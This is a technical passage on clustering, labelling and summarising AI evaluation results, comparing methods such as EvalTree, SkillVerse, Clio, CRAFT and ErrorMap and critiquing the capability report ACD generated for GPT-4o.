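Here a(i) is the task's average distance to the other tasks in its group, and b(i) is its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the task fits its group well. A score near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. A task alone in its group scores 0 by convention.

This example places six made-up mathematics tasks on a line instead of in 1,536 dimensions. Two tasks about counting arrangements are at 1 and 2, two about probability are at 4 and 5, and two about triangles are at 14 and 15. With two groups, K-Means puts the counting and probability tasks in one group and the triangle tasks in the other. For the task at 1, a is the average distance to the other tasks in its group (1, 3 and 4), or 2.67, and b is the average distance to the triangle tasks (13 and 14),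 or 13.5. The score is (13.5 − 2.67) / 13.5 = 0.80. With three groups, a falls to 1 and b falls to 3.5, because probability is now the nearest other group, so the score drops to 0.71.

| Task | Position | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Counting | 2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Probability | 4 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Probability | 5 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
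| Triangles | 14 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Triangles | 15 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Two groups have the higher average, so EvalTree would split the tasks in two. It would then apply the same procedure to each group. The four tasks on counting and probability have the highest average, 0.66, when split into two pairs, so the two topics separate one level down. At each step, EvalTree tries every number of groups from two up to a fixed maximum, and it continues until each task is alone at the end of a branch.

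The tree can hold groups of any size, so five cipher tasks could have their own branch. But EvalTree has no option to leave a group whole, because its search starts at two subgroups and the silhouette score isn't defined for a single group. It would keep dividing even thirty almost identical questions. Branches near the bottom can therefore be arbitrary, though they look as precise as those near the top, which may reflect real differences in skill.

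### Merging from the bottom

Tian and colleagues' SkillVerse also builds a tree, but from judgments about models' answers. A language model compares two models' answers to a request and writes a critique. SkillVerse splits the critique into single claims, such as that Model A failed to identify cities in Eastern Europe. Each claim has a model, a verdict and a task, and SkillVerse embeds only the task, whereas ACD's embedding includes the verdict. The verdict may still have some influence, since a critique is likely to mention requirements that the model got wrong.

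SkillVerse starts with every claim as its own group, then repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings. The merges form a tree called a dendrogram, and cutting across it at a chosen height gives a set of groups. A lower cut gives more groups, each of them smaller.

The six mathematics tasks illustrate this, with the distance between two groups measured as the average distance between their members. The three pairs form first, at a distance of 1. The counting and probability pairs merge at 3, and the triangle pair joins them at 11.5. Any cut between 1 and 3 gives three groups, and any cut between 3 and 11.5 gives two. A reader who wants more detail can choose a lower cut without repeating the clustering.

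Tian and colleagues cut their tree at two levels. They chose the levels with the elbow method, which finds the point where adding more groups stops making the groups much tighter. Often no point is clear, and the choice comes down to judgment. In their report on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the broad group for technical assistance includes calculations and estimates as well as work with times and dates. The model's success rate was 87.0 percent on the first and 59.3 percent on the second, so a single figure for technical assistance would hide the weaker skill.

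The method can't undo an early merge that later looks wrong. It also normally compares every pair of items, which is easy for ACD's 1,330 families (fewer than 900,000 pairs) but computationally demanding for 100,000 conversations (about 5 billion pairs).

Tian and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of tasks from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with the clusters. The clustering put 91.6 percent of the similar pairs together and kept 88.3 percent of the dissimilar pairs apart. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient, so it supports the broad divisions better than the fine ones. The researchers dropped pairs rated 3, which are probably the hardest to place. They also counted pairs rated 4 as belonging in the same cluster, although the instructions told raters that a 4 meant related but separate groups.

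### Choosing a method

| | t-SNE and HDBSCAN | Recursive K-Means | Bottom-up merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | Groups are dense regions, and the picture preserves them | Groups are compact and roughly round | Close items belong together at every level |
| Number of groups | Follows from the density settings | Highest silhouette score at each split | Depends on where one cuts the tree |
| Tasks that fit nowhere | Can stay unassigned | Always join a group | Stay separate until a high cut |
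| Suits | A first look at an unfamiliar archive | Large collections that need several levels of detail | Small and medium archives whose readers want different levels of detail |

For a map that reports success rates, either tree is easier to defend than clusters found in a t-SNE plot, because both trees group tasks by their distances in the embedding space. HDBSCAN has the advantage that it can leave a task out of every group, and it keeps this advantage when run on 50 dimensions instead of two. The choice of method probably matters less than whether the important groups still appear under a different method.

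### Checking that the groups are stable

All three methods produce groups even from an archive with no natural divisions. A basic check is to group the same tasks again with something changed and see which tasks stay together.

The easiest thing to change is the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. In K-Means, it affects the starting centres. ACD fixes the t-SNE seed at 42 and starts from a PCA layout, so changing only the seed may make little difference and would be a weak test. Bottom-up merging usually involves no randomness, but one can still test it by removing a random tenth of the tasks and rebuilding the tree. A tougher test is to change the settings, for example by trying perplexities of 30 and 100 or minimum sizes of 10 and 25. The toughest is to use a different embedding model, because this changes which tasks count as similar.

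The adjusted Rand index expresses the agreement between two groupings as a number. It looks at every pair of tasks and asks whether both groupings put the pair together. Some pairs will match by luck, so the index subtracts the number expected by chance:

ARI = (T − E) / (M − E)

T is the number of pairs that both groupings put together. M is the average of the two groupings' counts of pairs put together, and E is the product of those two counts divided by the total number of pairs. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

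The two groupings of the six mathematics tasks illustrate the calculation. Six tasks make 15 pairs. The two-group version puts 7 pairs together, and the three-group version puts 3 of those same 7 together and no others. So T is 3, M is 5 and E is 7 × 3 / 15 = 1.4, which gives an index of 1.6 / 3.6, or 0.44. Without the correction for chance, the agreement would be 11 of the 15 pairs, or 73 percent. The index is low even though one grouping merely subdivides the other, because a difference in level of detail counts as disagreement.

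Unassigned tasks need separate treatment, since they don't form a group. One can calculate the index for the tasks that both groupings assigned and report how many each left out. Large clusters also dominate the index. ACD's cluster of 185 families contains 17,020 pairs, while its smallest, with 19 families, contains 171. A new grouping could split up the smallest cluster completely without visibly changing the index, so each cluster needs its own check, such as the largest share of its tasks that stay together.

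The three short GPT-4o runs test a different kind of stability, that of the whole discovery process. Lu and colleagues plotted the tasks from all three runs in one t-SNE plot, coloured by run, and concluded from the overlap that ACD produces a stable "capability signature" for a model. The plot supports this only loosely, because it comes with no measure of agreement and shows where the tasks lie but not whether each run would produce the same clusters or success rates.

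The adjusted Rand index can't be applied directly because it needs the same tasks in both groupings, and each run invented its own. For each task, one could instead measure what share of its ten nearest neighbours in the original embedding space come from the other two runs. If the runs are the same size and contain the same kinds of tasks, the average should be about two-thirds. One could also cluster each run separately and match the clusters. Tian and colleagues did this with trees for three families of models, which gave 54, 58 and 55 clusters. They merged two clusters from different trees only if their centres were close and the regions they covered overlapped enough. Compared with human decisions, 92.6 percent of the method's merges were correct, and it found 98.0 percent of the merges that people had made.

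The clusters on ACD's map with striking success rates should be checked first. If a different embedding model moves half of the advanced mathematics families to the cluster of mathematical proofs, the wide gap between the two clusters' success rates may come mostly from how the software grouped the families.

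## Naming the groups and arranging them in levels

To interpret a success rate of 54.8 percent, readers need to know what the tasks were, and most will learn this only from the cluster's label. How well the label fits depends on which tasks and instructions the naming model is given.

### What the naming model reads

GPT-4o labels ACD's clusters from short descriptions of their tasks. Lu and colleagues limit each label to ten words and ban general terms such as "problem-solving", but one of the 25 labels is still "Advanced mathematical reasoning and multi-step problem-solving". Labels can also be vague without using banned terms. The largest cluster in the run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is labeled "Creative interdisciplinary design and analysis across multiple domains", which is within the word limit but would suit a large part of the archive.

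Big clusters often don't fit into one prompt, so the naming model may read only a sample. In Clio, a model writes a title and a short summary for each cluster from sample conversations. A sample can miss a small group of tasks entirely. Suppose again that five of the 104 families in ACD's puzzle cluster are about ciphers. A random sample of ten families would contain no cipher task about 60 percent of the time, and the label would then be unlikely to mention ciphers.

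Clio also shows the naming model members of other clusters for contrast. Given only the advanced mathematics tasks, a model might call them "mathematical reasoning", which is accurate but applies equally to ACD's cluster of mathematical and logical proofs. Given a few of the proof tasks as well, it can choose a name that distinguishes the two clusters. Examples from nearby clusters are the most useful, because "mathematical reasoning" already distinguishes the tasks from an unrelated cluster such as recipes.

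### Building levels from the bottom

Clio can find thousands of clusters in a large set of conversations, too many for a person to read easily, so it arranges them in levels, with a few dozen broad categories at the top. For example, an analyst can open "Explain scientific concepts and conduct academic research" to see narrower categories, down to one on cancer immunology.

The lower levels matter for oversight because they can reveal possible misuse that a broad category name doesn't. Tamkin and colleagues describe how an analyst might open the broad "Writing" category, notice a large cluster titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (text mass-produced to rank high in search results), and flag it as a possible breach of Anthropic's terms.

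EvalTree gets its levels from K-Means clustering, which splits the questions into groups within groups. A language model then names the groups from the bottom up. For each group, it takes the labels of the groups directly below and writes one that covers them all without adding anything. Its input at this stage doesn't include the questions, so it can't detect mistakes in the lower labels. The instruction to cover everything probably pushes the labels near the top towards long lists and abstract nouns.

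Clio builds its levels by grouping the finished clusters again and having a model write broader categories for them. It reached 94 percent accuracy on synthetic conversations, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. That accuracy partly reflects the levels, because the test measured whether Clio's small clusters ended up in the right broad category. The test didn't measure whether Clio's titles are good.

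Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, adapted Clio's method to test results. CRAFT starts from rubrics, which are lists of separate requirements for a good answer, such as citing the right statute. A model describes the capability behind each requirement, and CRAFT clusters these descriptions, so one task can count in several places on the map. In finance and law, 1,161 prompts yielded 20,443 requirements. K-means forms the smallest clusters, a model names each from a sample, and CRAFT then builds every higher level in four steps:

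1. **Draft.** CRAFT divides the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40 with similar names and descriptions. For each neighbourhood, a model reads these clusters, plus a few from outside for contrast, and writes candidates for broader categories.
2. **Merge.** A model pools the candidates from all neighbourhoods and combines those that overlap.
3. **Assign.** A model places each cluster in the one category that fits best. CRAFT shuffles the order of the categories, because language models can favour options by their position in a list.
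4. **Rewrite.** A model describes each category again from the clusters that it actually received.

The last step corrects labels that are broader than the clusters they cover. For example, if a category drafted as "legal reasoning" contains only clusters about contracts, its description should mention contracts.

The number of levels depends on how many clusters there are at the bottom (n_base) and how many categories the top should have (n_top):

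levels = max{ 2, ⌊log₂(n_base / n_top)⌋ + 1 }

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If we arrange ACD's 25 clusters under six broad categories, the ratio is about 4.2 and its logarithm is about 2.06, so the formula gives three levels. CRAFT reduces the number of groups by a roughly constant factor from one level to the next, which here would mean 25 clusters, then 12 categories, then 6.

If a dataset already has categories, CRAFT can keep them as the top levels and learn only the levels below. Gupta and colleagues did this with the domains and subcategories in their rubrics. An auditor could do the same with a list of dangerous abilities, and an empty category would show that the archive has no tasks on that ability.

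### Finding categories that overlap

While drafting categories, CRAFT can test the candidates by having a second model assign the same sample of clusters several times. If a cluster keeps moving between two categories, they probably overlap, and CRAFT revises the candidates until the assignments become consistent.

Suppose the candidate categories for ACD's map include "language and writing" and "professional knowledge". In ten trials, the cluster of legal tasks might be assigned to the first category six times and the second four times, because it involves both. If the categories were changed to "creative writing" and "professional documents", the cluster would clearly belong in the second.

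This check is useful and takes few resources, but it measures consistency, not accuracy. Most of ACD's clusters could be assigned to a category called "reasoning and analysis" in every trial, and readers could still learn very little from that category. CRAFT also rewrites the descriptions after the check, so it would be sensible to repeat the assignments with the final wording.

The evidence that CRAFT's trees are useful comes from training. Gupta and colleagues used the weak areas found by CRAFT and by EvalTree to generate training examples for four small open models, with the same budget for both methods. CRAFT gave the best average on separate finance tests for all four models and on legal tests for three of them. But CRAFT clusters requirements instead of whole prompts and also builds its tree differently from EvalTree, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the better labels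 or levels contributed.

CRAFT searches from the top for categories with low pass rates and accepts one only if it has more than 30 requirements. After choosing a category, it excludes all those above and below it. The training data worked better when CRAFT chose weaknesses from different levels than when it used only one, and the best single level varied with the model and the domain. A map should therefore keep all its levels, even if only one appears in the report.

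### Drafting the categories first

CRAFT, Clio, EvalTree and ACD all form groups and then find words for them. The alternative is to write a list of categories with descriptions and then decide what belongs in each. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, do this with failures, which they sort by what went wrong in the answer instead of by the subject of the question. Their method, ErrorMap, works as follows:

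1. **Describe each failure.** A model reads the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and gives the first major error a short label.
2. **Draft the categories.** A model reads a batch of these labels, with the number of times each occurs, and writes a list of categories. As further batches arrive, it scores the current list from 0 to 100 and revises it. A final pass looks for ambiguity and overlap.
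3. **Assign the failures.** A model places each label in the single best category, or in "Other" if none fits.

Repeating the second and third steps inside a category produces the level below. The instructions require each name to identify one skill, and they ban fillers such as "General" and "Miscellaneous". They also tell the model to prefer "Factual Error" to "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge", so that the same kind of mistake doesn't get a different category in every subject.

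In one example, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all positive whole numbers for which a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. There are three solutions, the different orderings of 10, 10 and 1. The model found all three but gave only one as its final answer, and ErrorMap labeled the failure "Incomplete solution set". A map organized by subject would count this as a failure at equations and would not show that the model had found the right numbers.

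The same answer also shows why such labels are debatable. The model tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number but never checked 9, the only other possibility, so "incomplete reasoning" could be an equally reasonable label. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that one mistake can fit several categories.

ErrorAtlas is a list of 17 categories of model failure, intended as a stable basis for comparing models. It was made by applying ErrorMap to the results of 83 models on 35 datasets. To keep the job manageable, the analysis used a sample of about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, some 7,000 in total. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did the analysis in about three hours. The most common category, with 15.6 percent of the failures, is "Missing Required Element", for answers that leave out something the task required. "Specification Misinterpretation" has 11.5 percent and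 "Logical Reasoning Error" 9.1 percent.

On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44 percent of errors had little to do with reasoning and were closer to miscalculation, miscounting or omission. This is a good reason to sort failures by cause, since a developer who sees a low "reasoning" score may try to improve the wrong thing.

But ErrorAtlas can't replace the success rates on a capability map, because its percentages are shares of failures. A model that almost never fails could still have half of its failures in one category. ErrorMap could use only about 150 of the 1,330 families in ACD's archive, and it would add an explanation of the failures to the existing map.

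### How far ErrorMap's own checks go

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the categories in several ways, mostly with a different language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the judge.

| What they checked | How | Result for ErrorAtlas |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each failure | The judge model accepts or rejects it | 89% accepted |
| Assignment to a category | The judge model chooses between the assigned category and a random other one | 92% matched |
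| Coverage | Share of failures that fit one of the 17 categories | 95.2% |
| Stability of the short labels | People compare 100 pairs of labels written with different prompts | 25% named a different error |
| Categories from a larger sample (15%) and a reworded prompt | People match them to the original 17 | 88% found again |
| Categories from a smaller sample (5%) and a smaller model | People match them to the original 17 | 52% found again |

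The 92 percent is less impressive than it looks because guessing would score 50 percent and a random alternative is often easy to rule out. A calculation error, for example, is hard to confuse with an unjustified refusal. A harder test would require a choice between the closest alternatives, such as "Logical Reasoning Error" and "Incomplete Reasoning".

High coverage is also easy to achieve with broad categories. A list with the single category "mistake" would cover everything. Coverage helps detect gaps in a list, but only together with a test of whether the categories are specific enough.

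The instability of the short labels is more worrying for anyone who wants to explain a particular failure, because rewording the prompt changed the diagnosis in a quarter of the pairs. An answer with two faults can have two acceptable diagnoses, so this is consistent with the judge model's high acceptance rate. The other pairs mostly differed in wording or detail, and these differences tend to disappear when a model groups the labels into broader categories.

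The broad categories seem fairly stable with a larger sample, but the 88 percent figure depends on some generous matching. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues paired "Naming/Symbol Error" with "Data Retrieval or Lookup Error", "Unit Conversion Error" with "Incorrect Data Handling", and "Counting/Enumeration Error" with "Statistical or Probability Miscalculation". Without these three pairs, 12 of the 17 categories, or 71 percent, would have reappeared. The smaller run had no counterpart to "Factual Error", which covered 5.7 percent of the original failures. That run used a different sample and a different model, so either could be the reason.

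They also report that the 17 categories don't overlap, but the lower levels of the tree cast some doubt on this. "Answer-Choice Mapping Failure" is under "Missing Required Element", while "Answer Choice Mapping Error" is under "Answer Selection Error". A repeated-assignment check like CRAFT's might have caught this.

### Using successes to mark where a failure pattern ends

A description based only on failures is likely to be too broad. A model that sees only a few failures, such as GPT-4o's wrong answer to a question with three arithmetic steps in a row, might write "fails at arithmetic". But if GPT-4o correctly answers similar questions with two operations, a better description would be "fails at arithmetic with three or more operations in sequence".

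ProbeLLM, the failure-search system described earlier, collects this sort of evidence on purpose. GPT-5.2 first writes a description of each error, and ProbeLLM embeds it together with the question. HDBSCAN then groups the failures. (Including the error is less risky here than in ACD's embedding, because ProbeLLM clusters only failures and computes no success rate for a cluster.) For each sizeable group, a model reads three kinds of evidence before describing the pattern:

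- failures near the centre of the group, which illustrate the typical mistake
- failures at the edge, which show how far the pattern extends
- for each failure at the edge, the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly

Huang and colleagues argue that all three kinds are necessary. Without the central failures, the description becomes vague or inconsistent, and without the edge failures, it covers too wide an area. Without the successes, the describing model can't identify what separates the questions the tested model fails from those it can answer. Human raters gave the finished descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness, but these ratings don't show how much the successes contributed.

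The nearest success is also only the nearest among the questions the search tried. It may differ from the failure in length, topic and number of steps together, so the describing model's choice of which difference matters is a guess. Questions that change one thing at a time would give a clearer boundary. ACD's archive keeps both successes and failures, so ACD could use the same kind of evidence for its labels with little extra work.

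### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label is too broad if it also describes many tasks outside its cluster, and too narrow if it fails to describe many of the tasks inside. You can test for both faults by mixing 20 tasks from the cluster with 20 from its nearest neighbours and asking a person or model that didn't write the label which tasks it describes. The table shows invented results for a cluster of multi-step algebra problems.

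| Label | Accepted from the cluster (of 20) | Accepted from neighbouring clusters (of 20) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mathematics" | 20 | 15 | Too broad |
| "Solving quadratic equations" | 6 | 0 | Too narrow |
| "Algebra problems with several steps" | 18 | 3 | Good fit |

The outside tasks should come from neighbouring clusters, for the same reason as in naming. If the outside tasks were all recipes and short stories, even a label as broad as "Mathematics" would get a perfect result.

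When no wording does well in both columns, the cluster probably mixes different kinds of tasks, as ACD's largest one may. A label that has to list three unrelated activities is a sign that the tasks should be regrouped, since renaming the cluster would only hide the problem.

A label that is too narrow can do more harm than one that is too broad. A reader who sees "Mathematics" knows that the cluster may contain many kinds of problem. But someone looking for other weaknesses in algebra is unlikely to open a cluster labeled "Solving quadratic equations", even if it contains relevant tasks.

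### Euphemistic labels

Some labels mislead by making the tasks sound nicer than they are. EvalTree built one of its trees from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The label of one category described "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication", but many of the requests in it were toxic, and models that complied with them ranked above models that refused. A reader who trusted the label would have thought the compliant models were better at ethical communication, when they had often won votes by answering toxic requests that more careful models refused.

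EvalTree's skill phrases probably contributed to this, because they leave out the specific content of each request, and that content is what makes a request toxic. A demand for an insulting message could become something like "adapting tone to an audience". The higher-level labels come from these phrases, so they can't restore the missing content. Zeng and colleagues reasonably used the strange rankings as evidence of a flaw in relying on human votes, but the label would have hidden that flaw from anyone who didn't read the requests.

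One way to find euphemistic labels is to run a classifier for harmful content on the original instructions in each cluster. If it flags many tasks and the label doesn't indicate harmful content, someone should read those tasks and rewrite the label. Clio's interface can already colour clusters by safety classifier scores, which makes such mismatches easy to spot. A simpler test is to show people the label and ask what a good answer to these tasks would look like. If they expect a helpful reply and most of the requests call for a refusal, the label is wrong.

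ErrorAtlas has a category called "Inappropriate Refusal", which it defines as refusing without good reason, but one of its subcategories is "Failure to Refuse Disallowed", which is the opposite mistake. A model that refuses harmless requests and a model that agrees to harmful ones could therefore get the same count in this category. It's worth checking that any category involving refusals contains only one of these two kinds of failure.

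### Labels that claim more than the tasks test

Some clusters on ACD's map have "visual" in their labels, but their tasks consist entirely of text. In the task with the three views of a solid object, GPT-4o had to "visualize" the object from written descriptions of the views. The label probably comes from the wording of the tasks. A reader who sees a success rate beside the word "visual" could conclude that ACD had tested GPT-4o on images. "Describing shapes from written measurements" would be an accurate label.

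One way to catch this fault is to give the tasks to a system that lacks the claimed ability. Llama 3 8B, which was also tested on the task families from the GPT-4o run, can't accept images. If it passes tasks in a "visual" cluster, those tasks don't require sight. Similarly, tasks labeled "web research" should be much harder for a model without internet access, and tasks in a cluster about understanding long documents should be harder when the documents are missing.

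Another way to check a label is to read the scoring rule and see what it rewards. A label such as "Quantum Biology and Computational System Design" suggests that the subject model can design working systems. If a judge model only grades a written proposal, the tasks test whether the subject model can write a convincing one, so the label should describe proposal writing.

Labels for failures can overclaim too, usually by naming a cause. One ProbeLLM description concerns a database design task in which the tested model stored authors' names in the table of books even though it had created a separate table of authors, so a change to a name could leave the two tables in conflict. The description then suggests that the model was copying familiar templates without checking the rules. The answers are enough to confirm the repeated data but not this explanation, though it is plausible. A careful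 label would describe only the repeated data and leave the explanation to a new test, for instance with databases that don't resemble any common template.

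## Writing the report and measuring what it leaves out

The cluster table for GPT-4o gives success rates but doesn't explain them. ACD therefore has the scientist model write a capability report, with an overview followed by a chapter on each cluster. Many readers will stop after the overview, so errors there matter most. In the sample report that Lu and colleagues published, parts of the overview don't match their table.

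### How ACD writes its report

The scientist model, here GPT-4o again, writes the report in three stages:

1. **Choose examples.** For each cluster, the scientist model receives the label, the number of tasks, the success rate and examples of the tasks. It comments on each example, then picks up to three surprising successes and up to three surprising failures. It may also pick none.
2. **Analyse the cluster.** It receives the names of the cluster's tasks, the success rates overall and by difficulty, and the chosen examples. It explains why each example is surprising and draws conclusions about the subject model.
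3. **Summarize.** It receives the cluster summaries and some overall statistics, and writes an abstract, an overview, and lists of insights, surprising capabilities and surprising failures.

Each stage uses less evidence than the one before. In the second stage, the scientist model gets details of at most six tasks, so for the puzzle cluster it gets only the names of the other 98 families. The third-stage prompt doesn't include any tasks, so the scientist model can't check the overview against them.

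The prompts also encourage sweeping conclusions. In the second stage, the scientist model has to connect its examples to "broader questions about LLM capabilities". In the third, it has to write "detailed and long" lists of surprising capabilities and failures, without the first stage's note that a list may be empty. The second stage does include one useful safeguard, an instruction to verify which capabilities the examples really test.

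### Why surprising examples are hard to choose

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of finding surprising tasks automatically, and neither worked well. In their survey, people who had used language models found GPT-4o's success or failure surprising on around 37 percent of tasks. At that rate, about 490 of the 1,330 families would count as surprising, but a report with six examples for each of 25 clusters has room for only 150.

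The survey question may be partly to blame. Participants could answer only yes or no, so mild surprise counted as much as astonishment. They also answered after reading GPT-4o's response, when it is hard to remember what one would have expected. Asking people to estimate GPT-4o's chance of success before they see its answer would probably work better. A success they had thought 10 percent likely would then rank as more surprising than one they had thought 60 percent likely.

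The researchers also tried asking the model which tasks people would find surprising. Its predictions didn't consistently match their views. It sometimes flagged trivial successes and missed failures they found striking. In the end, they chose the paper's examples by hand and searched the web for each one to make sure GPT-4o hadn't memorized it from a popular source.

Even this doesn't seem to have been enough. One of the successes is a version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle about five neighbours. The main text describes a new variant with 17 clues that the researchers couldn't find online. But the puzzle printed in the appendix has 15 clues, and they match the classic "zebra puzzle" almost word for word, so GPT-4o may have known the answer. (The main text and the appendix could be describing different tasks.)

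The model still chooses what goes into the automatic report, and is prompted to pick what would surprise an expert researcher. Its earlier answers to a similar question were unreliable, and Lu and colleagues list better selection as future work.

A more basic problem is that surprising examples are usually not typical. A failure is most surprising where the model almost always succeeds. GPT-4o passed 68 of the 69 families in the cluster on scientific reasoning and experiment design. If the scientist model picked three successes and the one failure, a quarter of its examples would be failures, but only 1.4 percent of the families are. In the sample report, GPT-4o wrote that the model "struggles with experimental design for abstract phenomena". That claim rests on at most one failed family and perhaps a few failed attempts at others.

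Surprising examples are still worth printing because developers can investigate them. But the scientist model should also get a few examples drawn at random from the cluster, and base its general conclusions on those and the success rate.

### Checking the sample report against the table

The table below compares five weaknesses named in the opening pages of the sample report with the results for the closest matching cluster. (The report's own percentages differ slightly from those in the paper's table, apparently because it averages over attempts instead of counting families passed.)

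| Weakness named in the report | Closest cluster | Families passed |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematical reasoning | Advanced mathematical reasoning and multi-step problem-solving | 17 of 31 (54.8%) |
| Pathfinding and chess strategy | Game design, rule creation, and strategy development | 18 of 22 (81.8%) |
| Basic mathematical proofs | Mathematical and Logical Proof Construction and Verification | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
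| Strategic planning | Strategic Planning and Ethical Decision-Making Scenarios | 44 of 48 (91.7%) |
| Experimental design | Scientific reasoning, hypothesis generation, and experiment design tasks | 68 of 69 (98.6%) |

Advanced mathematics clearly belongs on the list. The last three clusters all did better than the overall rate of about 89 percent.

The statement about proofs could still be fair, because it appears under "Surprising Failures", and it is surprising when a model that can handle hard proofs fails a basic one, whatever its success rate. But GPT-4o failed only two families in this cluster, and the report refers to "weaknesses in generating basic mathematical proofs" without giving a number. A developer who relied on this wording might work on proofs before puzzles, where GPT-4o failed 31 families.

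"Strategic planning" in the overview may refer to the game design cluster rather than the cluster of that name. The list of insights has similar wording for the game design cluster, where GPT-4o failed tasks on chess and pathfinding. The summary prompt includes an instruction to reference cluster numbers, and the insights identify their clusters, but the sentence about strategic planning doesn't.

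The omissions from the opening pages are more serious. Apart from advanced mathematics, GPT-4o had its lowest success rates in the clusters on puzzles (70.2 percent), spatial manipulation (74.5 percent) and data interpretation (77.6 percent). None of these clusters is named as a weakness there, although together they contain 55 of the 143 failed families. The three clusters listed under surprising failures together contain 20.

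The overview is meant to describe GPT-4o's capabilities and limitations in general, but someone who read only the overview would learn about two failed proofs and not about 31 failed puzzles. A list of surprises may not need to cover the biggest weaknesses, and the report also has a chart of success rates and a later chapter on each of these three clusters. The abstract also calls the subject model GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o.

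### How one origami answer became a claim about spatial reasoning

The report's first insight credits GPT-4o with "strong spatial reasoning". The evidence comes from the cluster on step-by-step instructions, and mainly from origami.

In one task, GPT-4o had to imagine folding a square of paper along both diagonals and both midlines, unfolding it each time, and describe the result. It answered that the creases form an asterisk and divide the square into eight triangles, which is correct. The claims then grow from one part of the report to the next:

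1. In its comment on the example, GPT-4o sees "a robust capacity for understanding and visualizing procedural instructions".
2. In the insights, this becomes strong spatial reasoning.
3. In the list of surprising capabilities, it becomes a "surprising proficiency" with possible uses in education and technical writing.

The answer doesn't establish even the first of these claims. Many origami instructions begin with the same four folds, so GPT-4o could have reproduced the crease pattern from text without visualizing anything. The success looks surprising partly because GPT-4o, as the scientist model, had rated the task 4 out of 5 for difficulty, though most people with a sheet of paper could do it in a minute.

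In the chapter's other printed example, the task is to give instructions for folding a paper crane, one of the best-known origami models. This task has the same problem and is also hard to score, because a judge model can check whether the steps sound right but can't fold the paper to test them.

Other results in the archive also count against the claim. GPT-4o failed 13 of the 51 families in the cluster on spatial manipulation, navigation and transformation, and the report's insights mention "limitations in spatial reasoning" in connection with the game design cluster. The evidence supports the summary that GPT-4o correctly described the creases left by four simple folds but failed about a quarter of the families on spatial manipulation.

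The legal cluster has a similar problem. GPT-4o passed all 41 families, from which the report concludes that it has a "surprising depth of understanding in legal principles" and recommends it for legal research. But GPT-4o also wrote these tasks and graded the answers that needed open-ended judgment. The results show that GPT-4o can write legal texts that meet its own standards. A lawyer would have to read those texts to establish more than that.

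People make the same kind of leap. In one version of the ACD paper's abstract, Lu and colleagues credit the system with revealing "thousands of capabilities", although the main run produced 1,330 task families in 25 clusters. In another version, they refer more carefully to "thousands of distinct tasks" grouped into "dozens of broader capability areas".

### What happens to one wrong answer

The arithmetic task described earlier shows how a finding can disappear. GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12 when asked to add 5 and 3, multiply by 2, and subtract 4. Lu and colleagues don't report which cluster the task is in. Its placement in the puzzle cluster in the table is an assumption, based on the task's instructions, which describe a sequence of "logical arithmetic puzzles".

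| Stage | What a reader still has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Published example | The instructions and the answer, 10 | GPT-4o's reasoning and its other attempts |
| Six-line summary | An example instruction and the verdict | The answer |
| Cluster average | 70.2 percent of 104 families passed | The task, and how easy it is for people |
| Cluster analysis | The task's name, or more if it was among the chosen examples | The instructions and the answer, if it wasn't chosen |
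| Overview | A weakness in "complex mathematical modeling and symbolic manipulation" | Any sign that GPT-4o can fail at simple arithmetic |

The missing reasoning matters to a developer because different mistakes lead to 10, and they may need different fixes. GPT-4o would have got 10 if it had doubled the 5 and skipped the other two steps, or if it had miscalculated 5 plus 3 as 7 and done the rest correctly.

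The cluster average doesn't show how serious the failure is. A correct answer would have raised the success rate for puzzles from 70.2 to 71.2 percent, the same increase as for solving a very hard logic puzzle. If the task was in the advanced mathematics cluster instead, that cluster's rate would have risen from 54.8 to 58.1 percent.

The overview is the most misleading stage because it suggests that GPT-4o's trouble is with complex mathematics. A reader would probably assume that the model can be trusted with three simple operations, but this task casts doubt on that.

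### Report Cards as a way to measure the loss

Comparing ways of writing summaries requires a measure of how much information they keep. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) proposed three tests in *Report Cards*: whether a summary is specific enough for a reader to tell two models apart, whether it agrees with the models' actual performance, and whether people find it clear and useful. They tried the tests on summaries of models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama.

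A report card describes how one model performs in one subject, such as high school physics, under about ten headings. For example, the entry on Newton's laws for Llama 3 70B reports that the model understands forces and motion well but misunderstands the third law.

Yang and colleagues generate the cards with an algorithm called PRESS (Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization). A writer model, usually Claude 3.5 Sonnet, builds each card from 40 questions and the tested model's answers:

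1. The writer model reads a batch of eight questions and answers and drafts a summary under a few headings. It may propose one to three new headings.
2. If the draft and the existing card are short enough together, PRESS simply joins them. Otherwise, the writer model merges them into one text.
3. PRESS repeats both steps with new batches, for five rounds in total. The limits are 768 words and 12 headings.

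Working in batches seems to help. When the writer model read all the questions at once, its cards tended to be too general and miss finer points. PRESS did better than this single-pass method in most of the subjects compared, and its final cards were better than its first drafts in all of them.

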